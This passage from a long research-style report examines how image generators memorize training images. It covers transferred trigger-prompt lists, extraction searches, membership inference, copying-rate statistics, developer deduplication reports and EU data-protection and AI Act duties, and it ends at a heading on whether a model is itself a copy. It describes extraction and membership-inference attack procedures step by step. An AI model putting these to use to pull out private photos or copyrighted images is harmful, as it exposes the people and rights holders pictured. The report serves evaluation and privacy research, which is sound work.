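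With so few images, developers risk tuning their methods to the list. For GUARD, the researchers searched for settings separately for each model and each kind of copy, and reported the best results on the same prompts they had used for the search. They did the same for the competing methods, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute scores. The best settings differ a lot. The search range for the repulsion r was 0.1 to 2 for version 1.4 and 2 to 6 for template copies in version 2. Nobody knows in advance which kind of copy a user's prompt will cause, so a service would have to choose one setting for all of them.

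Joo and colleagues provide some evidence that a method can work beyond the prompts used to tune it. Their method spreads attention across neighbouring words, then strengthens the words of the prompt and weakens the padding. They chose its settings on Stable Diffusion and applied them unchanged to DeepFloyd IF, which has a different text encoder and works directly on pixels. Template copies fell from 56 to 29 of 144 pictures, but a measure of how much people would like the pictures also fell, from 0.40 to 0.11. The 144 pictures came from only 11 groups of source images, so the effect on other images could be quite different.

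A fairer test would choose a method's settings on some of the memorized images and report its score on others. The images should be split by template family, because otherwise prompts for the same room or photograph would end up on both sides. MemBench and Webster's list cannot serve as the two halves without further checks, because Hong and colleagues built some of MemBench's prompts from Webster's. The test should also include prompts that nobody used to design the method, such as the everyday product names that Yarkoni and colleagues found to produce template copies.

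## Testing models for which no list exists

The published lists cover Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, DeepFloyd IF and Realistic Vision. Testers often have to judge other models, such as newer open generators or commercial services. They can try the old prompts, search the model for memorized images from scratch, plant memorized images in it by fine-tuning, or use membership inference to find out whether particular images were in its training data. Trying the old prompts takes the least work, but the results are the easiest to misread.

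### Trying old prompts on other models

Webster tested four other models with prompts found using Stable Diffusion. The table shows the number of copies of each kind, with Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 included for comparison.

| Model | Deduplicated training data | Verbatim | Template | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 | 0 |
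| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 32 | 15 |

(The paper's text says that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, but its table lists four.)

Hobbyists fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1 to make OpenJourney, using pictures and prompts from Midjourney, and Realistic Vision, which is meant to produce more realistic photographs. Neither fine-tuning removed the memorized images. Realistic Vision produced more verbatim copies than the original model, perhaps because it renders the stored photographs more cleanly, so more of them pass the pixel threshold. Majhi and Bagchi's calibrated test also certified mostly the same images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and Realistic Vision. A list made for one model is therefore a good test for any model descended from it.

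DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney do not descend from Stable Diffusion. For DeepFloyd IF, Webster used the 500 prompts that ranked highest on the edge consistency score in Stable Diffusion 1. Midjourney had no programming interface, so Webster entered about 100 prompts by hand and varied the number of denoising steps to look for copies. This produced 15 copies, which show that Midjourney had memorized some of the same web images as Stable Diffusion. The count doesn't show how often Midjourney copies in ordinary use, because Webster used the most promising prompts available and tried each one several times. It also leaves out at least one Midjourney picture that hardly changed between seeds but fell just outside the pixel threshold.

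### Newer open models and commercial services

Yarkoni and colleagues chose product phrases that produced template copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried them on three models from 2024: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Midjourney v6.1 and Flux-Schnell, the fast version of Black Forest Labs' FLUX generator. All three still produced some template copies, though fewer than the older models did. In Midjourney v6.1, the prompt "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" produced pictures that closely resembled a shop's photograph. The paper gives examples but no rates, so readers can't tell which of the three models copies most.

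The same researchers argue that Stable Diffusion 3.5 also retains fainter traces of training images. They took a beach towel's product description from Amazon and varied the design. Older models had reproduced the shop's picture of that towel. Version 3.5 did not, but its pictures contained recognizable elements of the shop's picture, such as a person in a particular pose. This is weak evidence, because advertisements for beach towels often look alike and someone who compares a new picture with a known one is likely to find some resemblance. To establish that the pose came from this source, the researchers would have to show that it appears less often with similar prompts for towels whose pictures were not memorized.

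In the mitigation tests, Webster's 500 prompts likewise produced few pictures on Stable Diffusion 3 that resembled their sources.

Midjourney has a longer record of copying. Hong and colleagues mention that prompts containing the word "Afghan" were known to reproduce the copyrighted "Afghan girl" photograph, and Bohacek and Farid used ten images that version 6 appears to have memorized. These cases show that a commercial service can reproduce training images, but people found them by looking for copies of famous pictures, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

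Kim and No wrote in 2026 that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX had not yet been systematically examined for memorization. The product-phrase trials are a start, but they do not give a copying rate for FLUX, SDXL (a larger Stability AI model from 2023) or any current commercial service. A service is also harder to test than a downloaded model because its operator can block or rewrite prompts before the model receives them, and can replace the model without notice. A test of a service should therefore state the date and the version name, and its result applies to the whole service rather than the model alone.

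### What a clean result on an old list means

An old prompt can produce a copy in a new model only if the new training data contains the source image, usually many times, with captions that resemble the prompt. The new text encoder must also turn the prompt into something close enough to what the model was trained on. If any of these conditions fails, the prompt produces a new picture, even if the model has memorized many other images.

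A list made for one model can miss many of the images that another model memorized. Webster found 17 memorized images in DeepFloyd IF using prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1. Hong and colleagues then searched for prompts on DeepFloyd IF and listed 51, so the old prompts had missed at least 34. Yarkoni and colleagues also found templates in DeepFloyd IF that they had not seen in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both models trained largely on LAION data, so an old list would probably miss even more in a model trained on licensed photographs or a company's private collection.

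Finding no copies of listed images does not show that a new model has memorized few of its training images. Suppose a tester runs prompts for all 151 MemBench images on the model and finds no copies. If the 151 were a random sample of the model's training images, the tester could say with 95% confidence that it has memorized less than about 2% of its training set (roughly 3 divided by 151). In a training set of a billion images, 2% is 20 million. Even this bound does not apply, because the 151 were listed after a different model copied them and are not a random sample.

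A developer can make the result more useful by searching its own training data for the listed source images. If only 31 of the 151 are there, the report should use 31 as the denominator. The developer can also count how often each image occurs. A clean result on images that appear thousands of times in the training data is evidence that something in the training prevented copying. An outsider can't do these checks, and after a clean result should report only that the model did not copy the listed images.

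A copy, however, proves that the model reproduces training images, whichever list the prompt came from. It makes sense to run the old prompts first, since they take little effort and may be enough to show that the model copies.

### Why deduplicated models still copy templates

Between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, verbatim copies in Webster's table fell by 94%, but template copies fell by only about half. DeepFloyd IF, which was also trained on deduplicated data, shows the same pattern. Webster attributes this pattern to families of images that share a template but differ too much for a whole-image filter to catch. Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from images on the web, where they often found more than 100 with the same layout but different colours.

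The two papers disagree about how the images were deduplicated. Webster says the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 compared them with a perceptual hash. Hong and colleagues say LAION-5B was deduplicated by web address, which would leave in copies of the same photograph hosted on different sites. If only matching addresses were removed, deduplication could hardly explain the loss of nearly all verbatim copies.

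Other evidence also suggests that duplication is only part of the explanation. Sharma and Martiniani cite earlier work in which text conditioning, the use of captions to steer the model, mattered about as much as duplicated images. Models trained with captions often copied training images, and did so much more than models trained without captions.

### Prompt padding in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

Kim and No trace the change between versions to how the model pads short prompts. The text encoder always receives 77 tokens, so a 20-token prompt with its start and end markers leaves more than 50 places to fill. Stable Diffusion 1 fills them by repeating the end marker. CLIP's training adjusts only the end marker's embedding to summarize the whole caption, so with a short prompt the image generator receives that summary dozens of times.

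To find out which parts of the input cause copying, they changed the embeddings of 458 trigger prompts in version 1.4 and compared each new picture with the one the unchanged model produced from the same prompt.

| Change to the text embedding | Average SSCD similarity |
|---|---|
| Set the end marker to zero | 0.95 |
| Replace all padding with the end marker's embedding | 0.85 |
| Set the words of the prompt to zero | 0.42 |
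| Set the padding to zero | 0.07 |
| Set the end marker and the padding to zero | 0.04 |

Removing the words after the encoder had processed them left much of the memorized picture intact, because the padding also contained their meaning. Removing the padding destroyed the picture. Filling the padding with exclamation marks instead of end markers reduced the similarity to 0.14, and setting the end marker to zero as well reduced it to 0.08.

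Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different text encoder, OpenCLIP, which pads prompts with exclamation marks. Kim and No conclude that this change, rather than deduplication, is the main reason version 2.1 makes almost no verbatim copies. They also observe that all known trigger prompts are shorter than 40 tokens and so get a lot of padding. This observation adds little support for their conclusion, because many web captions are short whether or not the model has memorized their images.

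The experiments are good evidence that the padding carries the signal in version 1.4, but weaker evidence about version 2.1. Version 1.4 learned to connect each memorized image with embeddings that include repeated end markers. Changing the padding may therefore break the connection without removing the image from the weights, just as adding a few random words to the prompt can. A model trained with exclamation marks as padding from the start could have learned the connection in another way. Settling this would require training the same model twice on the same data, changing only the padding.

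Comparing the models in Webster's table doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF have both deduplicated data and new text encoders, while OpenJourney and Realistic Vision inherited their memorized images from Stable Diffusion 1. Neither change was enough to prevent template copies, since Stable Diffusion 2 had both and still produced them.

Padding can also spoil a test by accident. If a tester runs version 1.4 in software that pads prompts differently from the original, most of the copies may disappear, making the model look safer than it is. The tester can catch this mistake in a few seconds by checking that the Lotz prompt still returns the Lotz portrait.

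### Searching a new model from scratch

A new search avoids the bias of an old list. The clearest early case is Imagen, Google's unreleased model. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues ran their 500-picture search on 1,000 heavily duplicated prompts and extracted 23 images, a rate of 2.3%. This rate is not directly comparable to the 0.03% of captions for which the same kind of search succeeded in Stable Diffusion, because that search covered 350,000 captions, most of them with fewer duplicates.

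The searches among unusual images allow a better comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500 outliers and Stable Diffusion none of 10,000. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates don't overlap (Imagen's starts at 0.12% and Stable Diffusion's ends at 0.04%), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The cause is unknown because the outliers came from different training sets and the models differ in size and design. A tester still can't assume that a new model won't reproduce rarely repeated images just because Stable Diffusion didn't.

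Without the training captions, the tester has to find prompts some other way. Hong and colleagues also applied their word-by-word search to Stable Diffusion 3, but they reported the results in an appendix and left the model out of MemBench's main counts. The search requires the model's weights and may need changes for newer designs. Flux-Schnell, for instance, generates a picture in a few steps without the usual guidance, so the tester can't assume a threshold that works on Stable Diffusion will also work on it.

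One way to set a threshold without known trigger prompts is to measure what is normal for the new model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, use such a method to detect memorization while a picture is being generated:

1. Generate pictures from about 50 ordinary prompts. At each denoising step t, record how far the compressed image moves, ‖δₜ‖.
2. Calculate the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of these movements for each step.
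3. For a prompt under test, calculate sₜ = | ‖δₜ‖ − μₜ | / σₜ at each step, and take the highest value.

A trigger prompt steers the model strongly towards one picture, so the compressed image tends to move unusually far. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the newer score found 99.2% of Webster's 500 prompts with eight seeds and 90.4% with one, at a 1% false positive rate. The noise-difference score did about as well, with 98.8% and 91.4%. The newer score has an advantage on a model without a list because its normal range comes from the model's own pictures. How many memorized images it would find there is unknown, because the 99.2% also comes from Webster's prompts.

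Huang and colleagues also noticed that the sampler affects how copies look. With PNDM, the default sampler for Stable Diffusion 1, memorized images often had oversharpened edges and damaged textures. With DDIM, the same prompts gave clean copies. A tester who sees damaged pictures from a new model should try another sampler before concluding that they are not copies.

Methods for grouping suspicious pictures may need adjusting too. Yarkoni and colleagues found that DeepFloyd IF's pictures had such low contrast that searching automatically for near-identical groups was impractical, so they had to inspect the pictures by eye. Before relying on an automatic search, the tester should check that it doesn't mistake different ordinary pictures made by the new model for near-identical ones.

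### Autoregressive generators

Some newer generators are autoregressive. They represent a picture as a sequence of tokens and predict each part from the parts before it, much as a language model continues a text, instead of using diffusion to build the whole picture. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large extraction test of such models. It covers three families, VAR, RAR and MAR, all trained on ImageNet, a research dataset of labelled photographs. These models take a class label, such as a dog breed, instead of a written prompt.

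The attack borrows from work on language models, which often complete a memorized text when given its beginning:

1. Give the model all the tokens of a training image, and let it predict the full sequence in a single step. Measure how far the prediction is from the original.
2. Keep the five best-predicted images in each of the 1,000 classes, which gives 5,000 candidates.
3. For each candidate, supply only the first tokens, and let the model generate the rest.
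4. Count the result as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original is at least 0.75.

The largest VAR model, with 2.1 billion parameters, reproduced 698 images, the largest RAR model 36, and the largest MAR model 5. Smaller versions reproduced none. The researchers checked the method on ImageNet's validation images, which the models had not trained on, and got no matches, so the supplied tokens alone were not enough to pass the threshold.

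Kowalczuk and colleagues contrast their 5,000 generations with the 175 million needed to extract about 100 images from Stable Diffusion, and conclude that autoregressive models leak much more. The comparison is uneven because their attack needs the training image itself, first to select the candidates and then to supply the opening tokens. Carlini and colleagues ruled out any procedure that takes the image as input, so under their definition none of the 698 images counts as extracted. The result shows that the model stores details of these images that the opening tokens don't contain, but not that a person could obtain them with a label or a written prompt.

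Lists of memorized images also seem to transfer poorly between models. VAR and RAR trained on the same dataset, yet only five images were extracted from both. A tester who used the 698 VAR images to test RAR would have found 5 of its 36 known copies and missed the other 31. Given so little overlap between models with identical training data, there is little reason to expect lists to transfer between models with different data.

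MAR, which leaked least, generates its tokens with a small diffusion network, and Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that this makes it more private. A later study, *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025), looked for the neurons most responsible for memorization in VAR and RAR. Changing them sharply reduced the number of extractable images with little loss of quality. In RAR, these neurons were mostly in the middle and later parts of the network. In VAR, which generates a picture at a series of increasing resolutions, they shifted from early to deeper parts depending on the resolution. A method that works on one design may therefore have to be applied to different parts of the network in another.

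### Planting copies by fine-tuning

A tester who can fine-tune a model can make it memorize chosen images. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 200 LAION images, each repeated 200 times. Other researchers made SDXL memorize 51 image–caption pairs. Huang and colleagues used both the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a version fine-tuned to simulate memorization.

The attraction is control. The tester knows every planted image, its caption and its number of repetitions, and never has to worry about dead links. But Hong and colleagues doubt that results on planted copies carry over to memorization in the original model, and there are several reasons to share that doubt:

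- Planted images make up far more of the training data. Even in a fine-tuning set of a million pictures, an image repeated 200 times would account for one in 5,000. Many images that Stable Diffusion memorized had about 100 near-duplicates, or roughly one in a million.
- The model sees planted images at the very end of its training. It saw most naturally memorized ones at many different points, with millions of other pictures in between.
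- The repetitions are usually exact, with the same caption each time. Copies on the web differ in size, cropping and wording.
- Plain repetition produces verbatim copies. It doesn't reproduce the template families that survive deduplication.

The coffee-mug experiment by Yarkoni and colleagues shows how much the last point matters, because two tests with planted templates gave opposite results on exact copying. They first photographed a mug in three places in their laboratory and pasted simple patterns onto it. After fine-tuning on these crude pictures, Stable Diffusion reproduced the scenes exactly. They then used three professional mock-ups, with designs blended in as a print-on-demand shop would. This time the model made no exact copies of the scenes, but it still combined them and reproduced single objects from them.

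Planting images is most useful for checking the test itself, because a new model has no known copies that a tester could use to confirm that the search and the similarity measure work. A tester can plant images in a duplicate of the model, with different images repeated 1, 10 and 100 times and a few template families included, and then see which ones the search finds. If the search misses images that the duplicate clearly reproduces from their captions, finding no copies in the original model is weak evidence that it memorized none.

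Fine-tuning SDXL to reproduce 51 planted pictures shows that its design allows memorization. It doesn't show what the original model has memorized, because the version that everyone downloads did not go through that fine-tuning. Only the developer could plant images before the main training, where they would be subject to the same conditions as the rest of the data.

### Membership inference on closed models

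Someone testing a closed service usually can't fine-tune the model or read its noise predictions. The remaining question is often whether the developer trained on particular pictures at all, which membership inference is meant to determine.

The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison group. If the suspected training images are web photographs from 2020 and the comparison images are from 2024, a method can separate them by style or subject without learning anything about the model. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* introduced LAION-mi, a benchmark that pairs images from Stable Diffusion's training data with similar images from outside it, after removing likely duplicates. The paper concluded that membership inference on large diffusion models remains difficult and that results from easier test set-ups had been misleading.

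In tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues on models trained on ImageNet, the strongest attack on a diffusion model identified 6.4% of the training images at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 94.6% for the largest VAR model and 49.8% for the largest RAR model. The attack on the VAR and RAR models compares the probability the model assigns to an image with its correct label and without any label, since the label raises the probability more if the model was trained on that pair. An attack that ignored the special features of each design still did better than guessing on autoregressive models but not on diffusion models, so better-designed attacks probably don't explain the whole gap.

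A rate of 6.4% is too low to support a claim about a single picture unless there are other reasons to suspect that it was in the training data. If half of the tested pictures were in the training data, about 86% of the flags would be correct, but if only one in 100 were, about 6% of the flags would be correct.

Testing a whole collection works better. Dataset inference combines the scores of many pictures and tests whether their average is higher than that of comparable pictures the model wasn't trained on. Kowalczuk and colleagues, using a t-test at the 1% level, needed as few as 4 pictures for the largest VAR model and at least 200 for diffusion models. A photographer with several hundred pictures online could therefore have enough material, provided there are unpublished pictures from the same shoots to compare them with. If the unpublished ones are mostly rejects, the test may detect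 the difference in quality instead. These attacks also need the model's internal predictions, which a closed service doesn't provide.

Bohacek and Farid's method needs no such access. It checks whether variations of an uploaded picture stay close to the original as the tester reduces the picture's influence. They could therefore test Midjourney, where most other methods can't be used. But they used pictures that the models were already known to reproduce, which are the easiest to recognize, and their controls for Stable Diffusion were not web photographs. Success in these tests doesn't establish that the method can recognize an ordinary photograph that the model saw once or twice. Before applying it to such a photograph, a tester should try it on a model with public training data, using real photographs from inside and outside the training set.

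## Using the results in release decisions and privacy assessment

Someone deciding whether to release an image generator usually receives a copying rate, and that rate depends heavily on what the tester divided by. These figures all describe Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Copies counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 94 extracted images | 160 million training images | 0.00006% |
| At least 940 near-identical pictures | 175 million generated pictures | 0.0005% |
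| 94 extracted images | 350,000 captions tried | 0.027% |
| About 170 pictures above 0.5 on SSCD | 9,000 random captions | 1.88% |
| About 13,500 pictures above 0.5 on SSCD | 30,000 pictures from MemBench's trigger prompts | 45% |

The 940 is a minimum because Nasr and colleagues required at least ten near-identical pictures for each image.

The smallest share is a lower bound. The search covered 350,000 of the 160 million training images, about 0.2%, and nobody knows how many of the others the model can reproduce. The 0.027% is the success rate of one kind of search among the most-duplicated images. The 45%, from Hong and colleagues, measures how reliably known trigger prompts work, and the 13,500 pictures show at most 151 different training images. The 45% is a good baseline for judging a mitigation but a badly misleading estimate of what users see.

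None of these figures measures how many copies of training images a released model will generate for its users. Estimating that number requires a sample of the prompts people actually type.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer draws 5,000 user prompts at random, generates one picture from each, and finds no copies. If the true copying rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

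(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For a sample of 5,000 pictures, the upper limit on the share that are copies is 0.06%, so a service that generates a billion pictures could still produce up to 600,000 copies. The table shows how the limit falls with larger samples and how long they take to generate, assuming two seconds per picture on one graphics card.

| Pictures without a copy | Highest rate still plausible | Copies in a billion pictures | Computing time |
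|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600,000 | 3 hours |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60,000 | 28 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 69 days |

These limits assume that the detector finds every copy and that each picture comes from a separately drawn prompt. If the detector finds only 80% of the copies, the first limit rises from 0.06% to 0.075%. Ten seeds for each of 500 prompts give 5,000 pictures, but much less information about prompts in general than 5,000 separate prompts would.

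Random sampling is a poor way to study prompts that are rare and risky. Yarkoni and colleagues found their product phrases in 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about two. Testing a few hundred such prompts separately and weighting the result by how often people use them works better. If 20% of these prompts produced copies, they would account for about 90,000 copies in a billion images, but a test of 5,000 random prompts would most likely find no copies from them.

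### Accidental and deliberate copying

Suppose a caption produces a memorized portrait on one seed in 1,000. A user who enters the caption once and gets four pictures has a 0.4% chance of seeing the portrait. Someone who wants the portrait and generates 3,000 pictures has a 95% chance, and needs less than two hours on one graphics card. A release report needs separate results for casual use and deliberate extraction, because a model can look safe when only casual use is considered.

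The main question about accidental copying is how often it happens. Users can hardly guard against it because they don't know when it has happened, as with the real face that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced. Developers also can't assume that a mitigation will prevent it. Yarkoni and colleagues tested one on the 43 product phrases that had produced template copies, generating three images per phrase. The number of phrases that led to at least one copy fell only from 28 to 22, and some of the altered prompts no longer produced the product the user had asked for.

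Deliberate extraction depends more on what the attacker can do. The operator of a hosted service can limit requests, block known trigger prompts and compare each output with a list of protected images before showing it. Someone who downloads the weights can bypass all of these safeguards and, if they already have the image, can often get around pruning too. A developer who plans to publish the weights should therefore test the model with every removable safeguard switched off. The developer of a hosted service should test the whole service, but should also test the model alone in case the weights leak or a filter fails. Publication is also hard to reverse, because releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

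### Harm to people and harm to rights holders

Of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. Another 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. By licence, 35% fell under an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse, and 61% had no explicit notice but may have been covered by the website's general copyright terms. Several of the rest had a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, which the model doesn't supply.

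The two kinds of harm often fall on different people. The Lotz portrait's licence allows anyone to republish it with attribution, so the photographer has little to object to beyond the missing credit, though Lotz herself may object to the copy. Nobody appears in the carpet seller's picture of a furnished room, but whoever owns the photograph may object. The T-shirt pictures can affect both the shop and the model who posed for it. Yarkoni and colleagues could identify one of the people in their copies by name. They also point out that these models were paid to pose, and that agreeing to appear in a shop's catalogue does not mean agreeing to appear in whatever a generator's users request.

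A test has to look for different things when assessing privacy and copyright. A tattoo or a haircut can identify someone even if the rest of the picture is new and the similarity score for the whole image is low. A rights holder may object only to a copied background. A reviewer who is already checking the copies can quickly label each confirmed one by whether it shows a recognizable person and what is known of its licence.

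The severity of copying matters as well as the number of copied images. Nasr and colleagues printed only pictures of public figures who had chosen to put them online, but they note that LAION also contains medical images of several patients, released by mistake. One reproducible image of that kind should weigh more in a release decision than a hundred copied pictures of rugs, but a copying rate counts them all equally.

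### What developers have reported

OpenAI describes a before-and-after test in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a post on its 2022 image generator. It took 50,000 prompts from the training data, generated images with an earlier model, and sorted them by similarity to the training image paired with each prompt. Staff then checked the closest matches by eye and found a few hundred copies, less than 1%. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the training data. OpenAI's example is a small template family in which the same clock drawing recurs with the hands at one o'clock, two o'clock and so on.

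OpenAI then deduplicated the data. To avoid comparing every pair of images, it split them into clusters and searched only within each cluster. In a trial on part of the data, one division into 1,024 clusters caught 85% of the duplicate pairs, and combining five different divisions caught 97%. The filter removed almost a quarter of the dataset. Many of the removed pictures differed from their duplicates in meaningful ways, as the clocks do, so the filter probably broke up some template families that a stricter definition of a duplicate would have kept intact. When people compared pictures from models trained with and without deduplication, they slightly preferred those from the model trained on the deduplicated data.

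When OpenAI reran the 50,000 prompts on a model trained on the deduplicated data, it found no copies. It also compared every output with the entire training set, which would have caught retrieval copies. A fall from a few hundred copies to none on the same search is strong evidence that deduplication worked. The result is still consistent with a copying rate of 0.006%, and generating one image per prompt will usually miss a training image that the model reproduces on only a few seeds. OpenAI also doesn't say in its post that the retested model was the DALL-E 2 it released.

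Stability AI's test for Stable Diffusion 3 is further removed from the released product because it used two small models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used SSCD to remove near-duplicates from the training data. To check the effect, they trained both small models on data without exact duplicates, but also removed near-duplicates above an SSCD similarity of 0.5 from the second model's data. They repeated the 500-picture search on the 350,000 most-duplicated images and found one-fifth as many suspected copies from the second model as from the first.

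The fivefold reduction supports the filter, but it provides little evidence about Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture and was not tested in this experiment. It also doesn't establish whether the remaining number is acceptable. The 500-picture search can miss template copies, the kind Yarkoni and colleagues later found in version 3.5.

*HiDream-O1-Image*, the technical report on an image generator from May 2026, also describes grouping the training images into 16,000 clusters by SSCD features and keeping one image from each set of near-duplicates, partly to reduce the risk of memorization. This removed about 20% of the training images, but a reader can't convert that figure into a copying rate for the finished model.

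Stable Diffusion 2.1 shows that deduplicating training data does not prove a model is free of memorized images. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, researchers identified about 50 clusters of LAION images with at least 250 duplicates each, and prompted the model with 40 captions from every cluster. Version 1.4 copied images from some of the clusters, but version 2.1 copied almost nothing. When the researchers searched a larger part of the dataset, however, they found memorized images in version 2.1 too. A developer who tested only the roughly 2,000 captions from the clusters would have reported almost no copying.

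### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters to developers whether a model trained on pictures of people counts as anonymous. Ireland's data protection authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The board answered in December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It rejects the idea that a model is anonymous simply because its weights contain numbers rather than pictures. Authorities have to decide case by case, and both of the following must be insignificant:

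- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or not.

The assessment has to cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they need and the available technology. The EDPB does not put a number on "insignificant", but it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for *any* person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. If a three-word prompt returns Ann Graham Lotz's portrait, the likelihood is not insignificant for her, even if the model would never reproduce the other 159,999,999 images.

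Publishing a trigger prompt presumably changes the privacy assessment too, because anyone who reads the prompt can extract the picture in seconds, even though finding the prompt may have taken months of computing time.

A test for near-copies covers only part of what the EDPB asks about. The EDPB says an authority should have evidence that no output relates to the people whose data trained a model before accepting that the model is anonymous. Stable Diffusion can generate a new but unmistakable picture of Barack Obama. A comparison with source images would not flag that picture as a copy, but it would still be hard to reconcile with the EDPB's condition. The EDPB also lists membership inference among the attacks to test for, so a developer that claims anonymity needs more than a prompting test.

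According to the EDPB, success against well-known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. The same limit applies to a clean result on an old list of memorized images. The EDPB expects authorities to consider how many tests the developer ran, how often and how well. Ideally, they would also find the results in the documentation, along with who ran the tests, when and how. The required depth of testing can vary, because a model that only a company's employees can use faces fewer plausible attackers than one that anybody can download. Output filters may lower the risk from queries, but not from someone with direct access to the weights.

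The EDPB's list of useful documentation includes the ratio of training data to parameters, but this ratio gives little reassurance by itself. Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters and 160 million training images, or fewer than six parameters per image. That is far too few to store all the images, but the model still memorized some of them.

A model that fails the anonymity test can still be lawful, but the developer has to comply with data protection law for the model itself, including having a legal basis for processing the data it contains. If the authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to assess whether the developer obtained and processed the data lawfully, in more depth where the deployment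 poses greater risks.

### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can show that they meet this requirement. These rules cover an image generator only if it counts as a general-purpose model.

Under the third draft of the code, signatories were to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model memorizes protected content to the point of repeatedly producing infringing outputs, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. The final version dropped this commitment, as the digital-rights association COMMUNIA (2025) points out, and covers only outputs. Under Measure 1.4 of the copyright chapter, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical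 safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users about them in the documentation.

For a hosted service, a good output filter might be enough to meet this commitment even if the weights contain thousands of memorized images. It is less clear what would count as a safeguard in a downloadable model, since users can remove any filter that comes with it. The measure contains no test, similarity threshold or acceptable rate, so a signatory can't use a particular score to prove that it has done enough. Under the chapter's own terms, signing the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law. Signatories must also accept substantiated complaints from rights holders, and a trigger prompt with the resulting image and its source would be good evidence for one.

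The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of older ones have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

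Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the law. In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) states that the AI Office supervises all providers, whether or not they have signed.

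Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, a duty that the office now enforces, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The summary won't identify individual images, but an outside tester may learn from it whether LAION or large shopping sites were among the sources, and so which prompts are worth trying.

### What a release test should report

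Neither the EDPB nor the code prescribes a test, so developers have to design their own. An adequate report would contain the following:

1. The exact model, the sampling settings and the date. The test should use the final weights, because early versions can look safer. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues on small models, membership inference found 7% of training images when picture quality was poor and nearly all of them when it was best, at the same false positive rate of 1%.
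2. Separate results for a random sample of real user prompts, for prompts chosen as risky (such as product names and captions of heavily duplicated images), and for a new search on the model itself. Old lists can be added, but they transfer poorly to unrelated models.
3. The number of prompts, pictures, copied images and template families in each group, with an upper confidence limit wherever the count is zero.
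4. The similarity measure and cut-off, the share of known or planted copies that the detector finds, and a false-discovery rate based on control captions.
5. A comparison of the outputs with the full training set, which usually only the developer can make.
6. How many copies show recognizable people, how many reproduce material that is known to be protected, and whether each copy is verbatim, template or retrieval.
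7. Results with and without safeguards. If the developer is publishing the weights, the result without safeguards should decide the matter.
8. The methods of deliberate extraction that the testers tried, the computing time they spent, who they were, and which known attacks they left out.
9. The copying rate, and the kinds of image, that would have stopped the release, written down before the test began.

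## Using the results in copyright disputes

If a model returns a near-exact copy of a detailed photograph, its developer almost certainly trained it on some copy of that photograph. The result is also a good starting point for arguing that the output infringes copyright. Whether the model itself counts as a copy is much more disputed. If it does, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy.

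### Whether the model is a copy

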